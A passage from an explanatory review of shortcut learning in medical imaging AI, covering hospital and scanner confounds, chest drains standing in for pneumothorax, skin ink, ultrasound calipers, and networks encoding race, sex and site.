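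Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department could serve as a shortcut, though a weak one. By the formula, ranking patients by department alone gives an AUC of about 0.51, because emergency films made up only 7% of the total and the two rates were not far apart. A model can therefore recognise a scanner perfectly and gain almost nothing from it. The gain depends on how unevenly sick and healthy patients are distributed across scanners, which a developer can calculate before training if someone recorded which machine took each film.

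Zech and colleagues also warn that a model might learn that portable films are more likely to show pneumonia. Many hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, so the model could pass an external test without being much use to a doctor, who already knows which patients were too ill to move.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) looked for such shortcuts without data from a second hospital. It used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with five facts about the patient, including age, sex and any recent fall, and 14 facts about the patient's care, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

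The image model predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same approach also predicted all 19 other facts from the image better than chance, and it told the two most common scanner models apart perfectly. A model given only the records of care predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve its predictions.

The researchers then kept the same 207 fracture films from the test set and chose a similar number of healthy films in four different ways.

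| How they chose the healthy films | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient facts and care | 0.52 |

When the healthy patients had come through scanners and departments similar to those of the fracture patients, the model did no better than guessing. In a preprint of the study, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) reported that the model caught about three quarters of the fractures in every version of the test, but its false alarms rose from 49 of 209 healthy films to 128 of 204. It had apparently been flagging people who resembled fracture patients and had received similar care, including those whose hips were intact.

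Matching on age and sex alone changed almost nothing. Public image collections usually provide those two facts, and a developer who adjusted only for them would have found nothing wrong with the model.

Badgeley and colleagues acknowledge that this was a weak model. To save time, they used a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers and trained only a simple formula on those numbers. The training set contained only 572 fractures. A stronger model might have learned what a fracture looks like, and one from the University of Adelaide apparently had. It was trained on twice as many films, and it zoomed in on the hip joint before examining it at much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 both on a random test and after matching, although the Adelaide records contained fewer facts to match on. Both models had the same narrow task, so a buyer could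 not have worked out from the task which one could recognise a fracture.

Hidden information can also cause a problem when it is medically relevant. Suppose a model detects from the X-ray that a patient is old and frail, and raises the fracture score. The doctor, who also knows this, then raises the estimate again. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the model's score as independent evidence in this way. Combining the score with the patient facts gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a single model that accounted for the overlap. The loss is small, but the doctor can't correct for it without knowing what the score already includes.

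### Mammograms with the breast removed

The same problems appeared in breast screening. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, studied 120,112 American exams, all from one university in St. Louis, and 16,693 British ones. Mammograms often carry view markers, printed labels that identify the breast and the angle of the image. The researchers erased everything except these markers and trained a model to predict cancer from the markers alone.

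On the American exams this model reached an AUC of 0.691 without seeing any breast tissue. On the British exams it reached 0.542, close to guessing. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to associate a missing marker with cancer, because American images without a marker were about twice as likely to come from a cancer case (2.6% against 1.2%). But by the formula above, a missing marker alone would give an AUC of only about 0.59 for a single image, so the model may also have used the markers' wording or position, or gained from combining several images of the same patient.

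View markers are easy to erase, and Tsue and colleagues erased them before training their main model. The model still showed the pattern from the pneumonia study, with a higher AUC on the pooled exams (0.945) than on the American exams from St. Louis (0.838) or the British exams (0.892). The British collection deliberately included extra cancers, so 31.4% of its screening exams in the test had cancer, compared with 0.9% of the American ones. Sorting the test exams by country alone would give an AUC of 0.876, higher than the model's AUC on the American exams.

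They called this the AUC paradox and reproduced it in a simulation. The model had an AUC of 0.7 at each of two hospitals, one with a disease rate of 20% and the other with 80%. When it also gave much higher scores to everyone at the second hospital, the pooled AUC rose to 0.85. If the model instead gives higher scores at the hospital with less disease, the pooled AUC understates how well it performs within each hospital.

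When the researchers retrained the model with the two countries matched in number of cancers and in number of healthy exams, the pooled AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.920. Yet the AUC rose within each country, to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones. The American test set had only 102 cancers, so the gain there could be due to chance. Still, anyone choosing between the two versions by pooled AUC would have rejected the one that scored higher in both countries.

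### What later work has found about site effects

Later studies have found site effects in many kinds of medical data, and newer network designs have not removed them. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained models on 13 datasets, including X-rays, CT scans and heart recordings. On average, AUC fell from 0.87 on internal tests to 0.68 on external ones. They also trained models on scrambled data. For an X-ray, this meant shuffling all the pixels, which destroys every shape and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark. These models still averaged 0.73 on internal tests, but only 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere. Brightness that reflected real disease, such as the whiter lungs seen in pneumonia, should have helped at other hospitals too.

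The most extreme cases came from the pandemic, when developers often took COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and healthy X-rays from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this design as close to the worst possible confounding.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large X-ray collections and tested them on all four. Although all the films were taken from the same angle, a separate network could identify which collection a film came from almost perfectly. When trained on CheXpert, two of the designs had similar average AUCs on CheXpert's own test films, 0.816 and 0.831. Those results did not predict that the first would score 0.880 on films from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and the second 0.543.

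These figures call for caution because Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once and averaged the AUC over six labels. One of those labels, collapsed lung, applied to only 48 PadChest films, about five of which would have been in the test set. Labeling rules also differ between the collections, which would lower external results even for a model that used no shortcut.

Training on more hospitals, an obvious remedy, can create a shortcut where there was none if the hospitals' disease rates differ. Compton and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in 108 comparisons. In each, they trained one network on a single hospital's films and another on films from two hospitals, then tested both networks at both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded each network's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

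Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though the extra training films came from one of the hospitals in the test. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose hospital pointed to the right answer and fell for those whose hospital pointed to the wrong one, which is what a hospital shortcut would produce. Results were especially poor for pneumonia, and Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on the hospital when the disease itself is hard to see.

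This result looks worse than that of the 2018 pneumonia study, in which adding a second hospital left the AUC at each site almost unchanged. Both can be true because accuracy depends on a threshold and AUC does not. If a network lowers every patient's score by the same amount at a hospital with little pneumonia, it will miss more of the sick patients there at a fixed threshold, but it will rank that hospital's patients just as well as before.

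The effect also occurs outside X-ray imaging. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* examined models that tell two types of lung cancer apart in tissue samples. When the training data included only one of the two types from a particular medical centre, the models made almost no mistakes on that type at that centre, but they misclassified the other type there more often than before. This happened with all three network designs tested. Researchers often try to remove site differences from brain scans by adjusting the average and spread of each measurement, but *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that a simple classifier can sometimes still identify the site.

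Collecting data from many scanners makes each one less useful as a clue to who is sick. But according to *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, this works only if there are enough patients and each scanner has seen a similar mix of sick and healthy people. Hospitals seldom spread patients across scanners that evenly, because they tend to send the sickest to particular departments.

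## What happens when traces of treatment stand in for the disease?

A metal token or a scanner's noise can predict disease because of how hospitals divide up their patients. A chest drain predicts it more directly, because doctors insert the drain to treat the disease. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the drain is a plastic tube that lets it out. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient who already has a drain is in much less danger. Patients without a drain therefore most need a pneumothorax detector, but most of the pneumothorax films in the public collections that researchers have checked show patients who have one.

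### How drains get into the labels

Suppose someone arrives at an emergency department with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The first X-ray shows air beside the lung and no drain. A doctor inserts a drain, and over the next few days staff take more X-rays to see whether the lung is expanding again. The radiologists' reports keep mentioning the pneumothorax until the air has gone, so software that labels X-rays from the reports marks each of these as positive. The patient has now contributed one untreated positive image to the dataset and perhaps three treated ones.

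A network trained on such films can reduce its training error by detecting either the air or the tube, and the tube is often easier to see. Radiologists commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces, but people with no medical training can learn to spot a drain. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) had two such people read guides to tubes on X-rays and then label 3,709 pneumothorax films from ChestX-ray14 for drains. A drain detector trained on their labels reached an AUC of 0.92 on other films they had labeled and 0.90 on films a radiologist had labeled. ChestX-ray14's disease labels were less reliable, agreeing at best moderately with three other sets of labels from experts who had looked at the images.

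### What a radiologist noticed in the errors

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a copy of CheXNet that John Zech, who led the 2018 pneumonia study, had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. ChestX-ray14 does not record drains, so Luke Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, labeled them by hand in the test films. The researchers could then calculate results separately for films with and without drains.

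| Pneumothorax films in the test | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The overall AUC closely matched the published figure for this kind of model, so a developer would have seen no cause for concern in it. But at the threshold in the last column, the model missed about 1% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 15% of those without one.

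Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, but their AUCs suggest a lower share. If they compared pneumothorax films with and without drains against the same films of patients without pneumothorax, a share of 80% would give an overall AUC of 0.91, and a share of about 60% would give the 0.87 they found. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax films (63%) in the collection's standard test set, which may not be the same films. By either figure, most of the pneumothorax films showed a drain.

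The positive predictive value, or share of flagged patients who have the disease, was 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without. Some of this difference may arise because there were fewer cases without drains. If the same false alarms counted against both groups, having a quarter as many cases without drains as with them would lower the value from 0.90 to about 0.69, even if the model detected both equally well. The AUCs are better evidence because they do not depend on how many patients are in each group.

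### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data in which one label covers distinct kinds of case that nobody has labeled separately. They suggest that a model might do badly on one kind of case because that kind is rare, is often mislabeled, has subtle signs, or lacks a shortcut that the other cases have.

A model can do worse on some groups of cases without relying on a shortcut. The Adelaide hip-fracture model, whose AUC stayed at 0.99 when researchers matched patients, caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones in the test. On limb X-rays that radiologists had labelled only as normal or abnormal, another model reached an AUC of 0.98 for films showing metal implants and 0.76 for those showing worn joints. It did better on implants even though they made up only 11% of the abnormal films, compared with 43% for worn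 joints. The researchers suggest that metal is easier to see, which would also help explain why a network learns to recognise drains.

Developers usually look for groups on which a model performs poorly by dividing patients by recorded facts such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method cannot expose a failure tied to something nobody recorded. Chest drains were not recorded, even though anyone who looked at the films could see them.

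The scope claim has a problem because a task with a narrow label may not be narrow. The training films for "detect pneumothorax" combine two tasks, finding air in untreated patients and recognising patients whose treatment is under way. A hospital needs the first much more, but a model can do well on the combined test by being good mainly at the second.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 films with pneumothorax, 80% show a drain, and the model catches 95% of the cases with a drain and 60% of those without one.

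| | Films | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Without a drain | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |

The developer reports a sensitivity of 88%. An emergency department installs the model to check patients when they arrive. None of them has been treated yet, so the model misses 40% of their pneumothoraces, rather than the 12% the department would have expected from the reported figure.

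If d is the share of cases with a drain, the overall sensitivity is:

0.95d + 0.60(1 − d)

The same model would have a sensitivity of 77.5% if half the test cases had drains. A developer could therefore raise the reported sensitivity by including more follow-up films, without improving the model. A buyer can learn little about untreated patients from the overall figure unless the developer also reports d and the sensitivity for at least one of the two groups.

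Undrained patients make up a fifth of the cases here but two thirds of the misses. A radiologist who reads through the misses has a good chance of noticing this pattern, as happened with the CheXNet copy, but the overall figure doesn't show it.

### Are untreated cases just harder to see?

The gap in performance between drained and undrained patients does not by itself prove that a model uses the drain. Doctors may leave a small pneumothorax to heal without one, and small pneumothoraces are hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this could have exaggerated the gap in their results. Separating the two explanations requires X-rays labelled with both the size of the pneumothorax and whether there is a drain. Including patients with a drain but no pneumothorax also helps, because a model that relies on the drain should give them high scores.

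In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues in Munich assembled 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of them with pneumothorax. They used these to test CheXNet and a second model trained on similar data. CheXNet was better at detecting larger pneumothoraces. For a pneumothorax on one side of the chest, its AUC was 0.722 if the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm and 0.818 if it was over 2 cm.

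Tubes had a larger effect on the models' performance. The models could not distinguish pneumothorax patients who had no tube from other patients who had one. CheXNet's AUC rose to 0.875 when the comparison was between patients with both a large pneumothorax and a tube and patients with neither.

A follow-up study by the same group, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), tested models on about half of these films. Its counts can be used to check whether pneumothorax size explains the effect of tubes. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, tubes were about equally common whether it was small (75%), medium (78%) or large (72%), so the patients without tubes did not have noticeably smaller pneumothoraces. A later benchmark, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, also found that CheXNet did poorly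 on cases without tubes at every size.

The counts also show that checking only for a tube would have identified pneumothorax on these films better than the established models trained only on public collections. Tubes appeared in 74.9% of the films with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7% of the films without pneumothorax. The formula from the pneumonia study, with tubes in place of hospitals, gives an AUC of (1 + 0.749 − 0.127)/2, or 0.81. The models reached at most 0.778.

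Rueckel and colleagues also trained a model on films in which people had outlined the pneumothorax itself. This narrowed the gap, but the AUC was still higher for cases with tubes (0.892) than for cases without (0.831).

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, went further and tested a network separately on films in which the drain was misleading. They trained it on CheXpert films chosen so that about three quarters of the pneumothorax patients had a drain and about three quarters of the other patients did not, a slightly weaker link than in the Munich films. When the drain always matched the diagnosis, the network's AUC was 0.995. On films that showed a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung, it was 0.23. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network usually scored patients without a pneumothorax higher than patients with one.

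Each of these two tests used only about 50 films, and an imperfect detector produced the drain labels. But the AUC on misaligned cases hardly varied when the researchers repeated the training ten times. A network using only the drain would have had an AUC of zero on those cases, so this one had also learned something about collapsed lungs. Recalibrating its scores recovered much of the lost performance.

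### Why the shortcut works at every hospital

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues checked whether the problem would appear in a different collection. They trained networks of the same general design on CheXpert films from Stanford, with training sets of four sizes. CheXpert had no drain labels either, so two data science students added them for a sample of films. The researchers then tested the networks on CheXpert and on the NIH's ChestX-ray14, which had supplied no training films. Each test used 300 films with pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the films without pneumothorax showed a drain. These are the average AUCs:

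| Training films | CheXpert, with drain | CheXpert, no drain | NIH, with drain | NIH, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Training on six times as many films improved the results in every column but left most of the gap. The gap was also wider at the NIH than at Stanford. With the largest training set, the networks did at least as well on treated patients from a hospital system they had never seen (0.81) as on untreated patients from the hospital that supplied their training films (0.77).

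A shortcut based on drains works wherever the model is installed, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax. The two appear together in Stanford, Maryland and Munich. By contrast, a network that has learned a site shortcut, such as associating Mount Sinai's metal token with pneumonia, gains nothing from it in Indiana, where the films do not carry that token.

This makes an external test much less useful. If the second hospital in the worked example also has drains in 80% of its pneumothorax films, the model will again score 88%, and the developer will conclude that it generalises. On an equal mix of drained and undrained cases, the networks trained on 24,000 films had an AUC of 0.81 at Stanford and 0.74 at the NIH. A developer who saw only those two figures could reasonably attribute the drop to different scanners or labeling rules. They could not tell that the AUC at the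 NIH differed by 0.16 between treated and untreated patients.

The remedies for site shortcuts do not help much either. A developer could collect films from a hundred hospitals and balance the dataset so that pneumothorax is equally common at each, and most of the positive films might still show a drain. Restricting the model to the hospital where it was tested would not help, because the link between drains and pneumothorax does not hold from the emergency department to the ward. Even for a single patient, the model may give a low score to the first film, when the diagnosis would be useful, and a high score to the next, after a doctor has diagnosed the pneumothorax and inserted a drain.

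A separate result for patients without drains does expose the shortcut. Researchers have since used drain subgroups to test other kinds of model. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial one in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), and Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested image-and-text models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025). The drain labels also need checking. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five films without pneumothorax from a set that a program had labeled for drains, and three that it had marked as having no drain did have one.

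### Ink on the skin

Medical care leaves other marks on images besides drains. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink, for example before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas without ink and again with it, then cropped the ink out of the pictures.

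| Pictures | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Adding ink reduced specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, which more than tripled the false alarms. Differences between patients cannot explain this, because the same moles appeared in each set. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training pictures, which would have taught the network to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

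The AUC fell much less than the specificity, because ink raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike.

The ink caused false alarms, whereas a model that relies on drains misses cases in patients without them. A false alarm on a mole may lead to an unnecessary operation, which is less serious than a missed melanoma. But inked moles are often ones a dermatologist already suspected, so the model's result partly reflects that suspicion.

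Cropped pictures also produced fewer false alarms than the original pictures without ink (3 versus 17), a difference the ink cannot explain. Something else in the surrounding skin may have misled the network, or the network may work better when the mole fills more of the picture.

### Measurement marks in ultrasound

In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that models that outline organs can also rely on traces of care, even though a label or a ruler cannot show them where every part of the boundary lies. They trained a network to outline structures in 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy. In routine scans, the operator freezes the picture and then adds text and calipers, which are small marks for measuring the structure. The saved images used for training often included the text and calipers, but a network that highlights organs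 during a live scan has to work before anyone adds them.

The researchers erased the marks from the test images and compared the outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The score is 100% if the outlines coincide and 0% if they do not overlap.

| Structure | Score with marks | Score without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 77.0% | 70.9% |
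| Fetal abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| Fetal thigh bone | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| Mother's cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% |

These losses are much smaller than the failures with drains and ink, and erasing the marks might have slightly damaged the images. Lin and colleagues therefore also used 110 recordings of real examinations to compare the network's outlines on the same frozen picture before and after the operator added the marks. The anatomy did not change, so the two outlines should have been identical, but for the cervix they overlapped by only 82% on average. A network trained on images with the marks erased gave outlines that overlapped by 97%.

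## Do developers know what information a narrow model picks up?

Chest drains, ink and calipers are visible, so a developer who looked through enough images could have listed them in advance. The scope claim assumes more generally that developers who know a model's task and inputs also know what information it uses. Researchers have tested this assumption by searching disease models for information that nobody meant to teach them, and by training networks to predict things that people cannot see in the images.

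### The Parkinson's classifier

In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues examined a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans. They used 1,880 MRI scans from 41 centres, 867 from patients and 1,013 from healthy people. Before training, software removed the skull from each scan, corrected uneven brightness and aligned the brain to a standard template. They trained the network on only the processed scans and the diagnoses, and it classified 74% of held-out scans correctly.

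Most layers of a network like this turn the scan into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of disease. Souza and colleagues froze every layer except the last, so the features stayed as the Parkinson's training had left them. They then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one to predict each person's sex instead of the diagnosis. They did the same for the scanner model and the centre. A new layer of this kind, often called a probe, can only reweight the existing features, so if it succeeds, the features already contained the information.

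| What the last layer predicted | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (original layer) | 2 | 74% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Centre | 41 | 71% |

The result for sex is weaker than it looks. Men made up 262 of the 402 people in the test, so always answering "male" would have been right 65% of the time. The probe correctly classified 92% of the men but only 45% of the women. The results for scanner and centre are more striking because each had many possible answers.

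Sex could not have helped the network with its task, since 46% of both the men and the women in the database had Parkinson's. The features contained some information about sex anyway, perhaps because the parts of the brain that matter for the diagnosis also differ between men and women. Knowing which centre the data came from could have helped a great deal. For example, one of the 41 centres had supplied data only from healthy people.

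### Encoding information and using it

A probe can show that a network encodes a piece of information without showing that the network uses it. Suppose a network has two features, x and y. Its last layer adds them to get a disease score, and a probe for the hospital subtracts y from x. A patient's X-ray from one hospital gives x = 3 and y = 1, and the same patient's X-ray from another hospital gives x = 1 and y = 3. The probe's result changes from 2 to −2, which identifies the hospital, but the disease score is 4 both times.

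In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make the general argument that a successful probe is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a model uses some information. They compare a probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

Souza and colleagues therefore used a statistical analysis to divide the link between people's true and predicted diagnoses into an indirect part, which ran through the probe's prediction of the centre, and a direct part, which did not. The two parts were about equal (1.50 and 1.49). For the scanner, the indirect part was smaller (0.73, against 2.00 for the direct part). They did not run the analysis for sex, which had no significant association with the disease.

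This is better evidence than the probes alone that the model uses the information, but still a correlation. When a centre supplied scans mostly from healthy people, those scans contain both the centre's traces and real signs of health, and a regression may not be able to separate them. Nobody altered the scanner's traces in a scan to see whether the Parkinson's score changed.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured separately whether a model's features encode patient characteristics and whether a disease classifier uses them. They studied foundation models, which developers train on large, varied data and then adapt to many tasks, but the method would suit a narrow model too. For each of 24 characteristics, they removed the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic,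 then retrained a simple disease classifier on the rest. If the classifier had depended on the characteristic, its AUC should fall.

| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The probe predicted sex from the features more accurately than any other characteristic, but removing that information barely changed the model's performance. Removing information about heart failure reduced performance the most, although the probe predicted it less accurately. The size of the drop depended much more on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the disease in that hospital's records than on how accurately the probe predicted it.

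The fall after removing information about heart failure doesn't show that the classifier relied on a shortcut. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, so removing that information also removes real evidence of disease. The method also removes only linear traces, and a more flexible network could still recover race from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.91. So the result holds for simple classifiers at one hospital, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model uses everything it encodes.

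### Recognising race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally assumed that a medical image does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals, so the networks were not relying mainly on one hospital's practices. Networks could also tell Black from White patients on chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

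The researchers then looked for an explanation and could not find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model given age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, but clipping the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

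Damaging the images did not reveal the source either:

- **Fine detail only:** the researchers filtered out all the broad shapes. Networks trained on the filtered images still recognised race well after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.
- **Noise and blur:** the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with added noise, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 with blurring.
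- **Low resolution:** the AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance.
- **Small pieces:** one ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole.

A developer who wanted to keep race out of a chest X-ray model would therefore not know what to remove. Cropping or shrinking the image enough to hide race would also hide most diseases.

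*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a chest X-ray foundation model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging. The radiologists tried to judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. The study concluded that the model encoded this information beyond human levels.

How well a model recognizes race depends on the kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. Race was harder to predict, and those results carried over poorly to other institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from other differences between the patient groups. A developer could not have worked out from the task alone that X-rays and ultrasound would differ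 in this way.

Gichoya and colleagues mostly trained their networks to recognise race, which shows that the images contain this information, but not that a pneumonia detector would pick it up. As Glocker and colleagues recount, they also used a probe to predict race from the features of disease models. That is evidence that the models encoded race, but not that they used it to detect disease.

### Refried beans and beer

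Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, habits that a knee cannot reveal. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. The networks did surprisingly well. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

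An earlier study by the same group suggests how this could happen. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients differed considerably between the centres. Suppose two centres each have 1,000 patients, and 600 avoid refried beans at one but only 300 at the other. By the formula from the pneumonia study, a network that recognised only the centre would predict bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.65.

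The absurd target makes the result easier to interpret. Eating refried beans leaves no mark on a knee, so a model that predicts it from a knee X-ray must be using something correlated with eating them. This could be the scanner, but it could also be age or sex, which are linked to diet and which X-rays can contain information about. If the model instead predicted who will need a new knee, it may have found an early sign of disease or used a shortcut, and its score would not be enough to tell which. A researcher who started with that target could have mistaken the same score for a medical discovery.

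Hill and his colleagues tried to remove the cues they suspected, such as differences in equipment and the markers that clinical sites put on their films. This helped only slightly because, Hill said, a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another that it had previously ignored. He said a network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The study measures which cues a network can extract when trained to do so. A network trained to detect arthritis can learn from real signs of arthritis, so it might make little use of these cues. The bean result shows that the cues exist and that there are more of them than the researchers could list.

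### Demographic shortcuts at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether disease models use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, each for one of four tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart or judging that a film shows nothing wrong. For each network, they fitted probes for age, sex and race, and measured the gap between groups in the most harmful error, which was missing a disease or calling a sick patient healthy.

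The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. Networks whose features revealed more about a characteristic tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "nothing wrong" task and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Yang and colleagues accept that a network can encode a characteristic without using it, but one would expect this pattern across many networks if some of them used the information. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* relies on the same kind of correlation.

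Several training methods closed the gaps in Boston without much loss of AUC, but the improvement often did not carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and characteristic, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. A developer therefore could not rely on a fairness test at one hospital to predict fairness at another. Choosing the networks whose features revealed least about the patient's group worked better, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gaps in Boston.

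Other researchers question how much of these gaps comes from shortcuts. Glocker and colleagues tested a network on films from the same Boston hospital. They set the threshold so that the network would wrongly call 20% of patients with some finding clear. Among Black patients, the rate was 25%. When the researchers resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, that rate fell to 21%. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from differences between the patient groups in the test.

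*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. None showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. But with the same threshold for all patients, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 films without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The same pattern appeared in classifiers built on the features of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about X-rays.

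Lotfinia and colleagues sensibly suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. But equal AUCs do not rule out a demographic shortcut, because raising every score in a group by the same amount adds false alarms without changing the group's AUC. A model that correctly reflects a higher disease rate in the group can produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, developers need to know what information the model used, which they cannot learn from the AUCs or error rates.

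### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tumour. Laboratories preserve, stain and scan these slices, and each step varies between hospitals. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from many hospitals. Networks identified the hospital that contributed each slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the accuracy achieved from slides.

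Laboratories have software that adjusts slides to a common colour scheme. With every version the researchers tried, the average AUC for recognising a slide's hospital stayed above 0.85 for all six cancers. Correcting colour, the difference a person would notice, left other differences in place, including some in texture.

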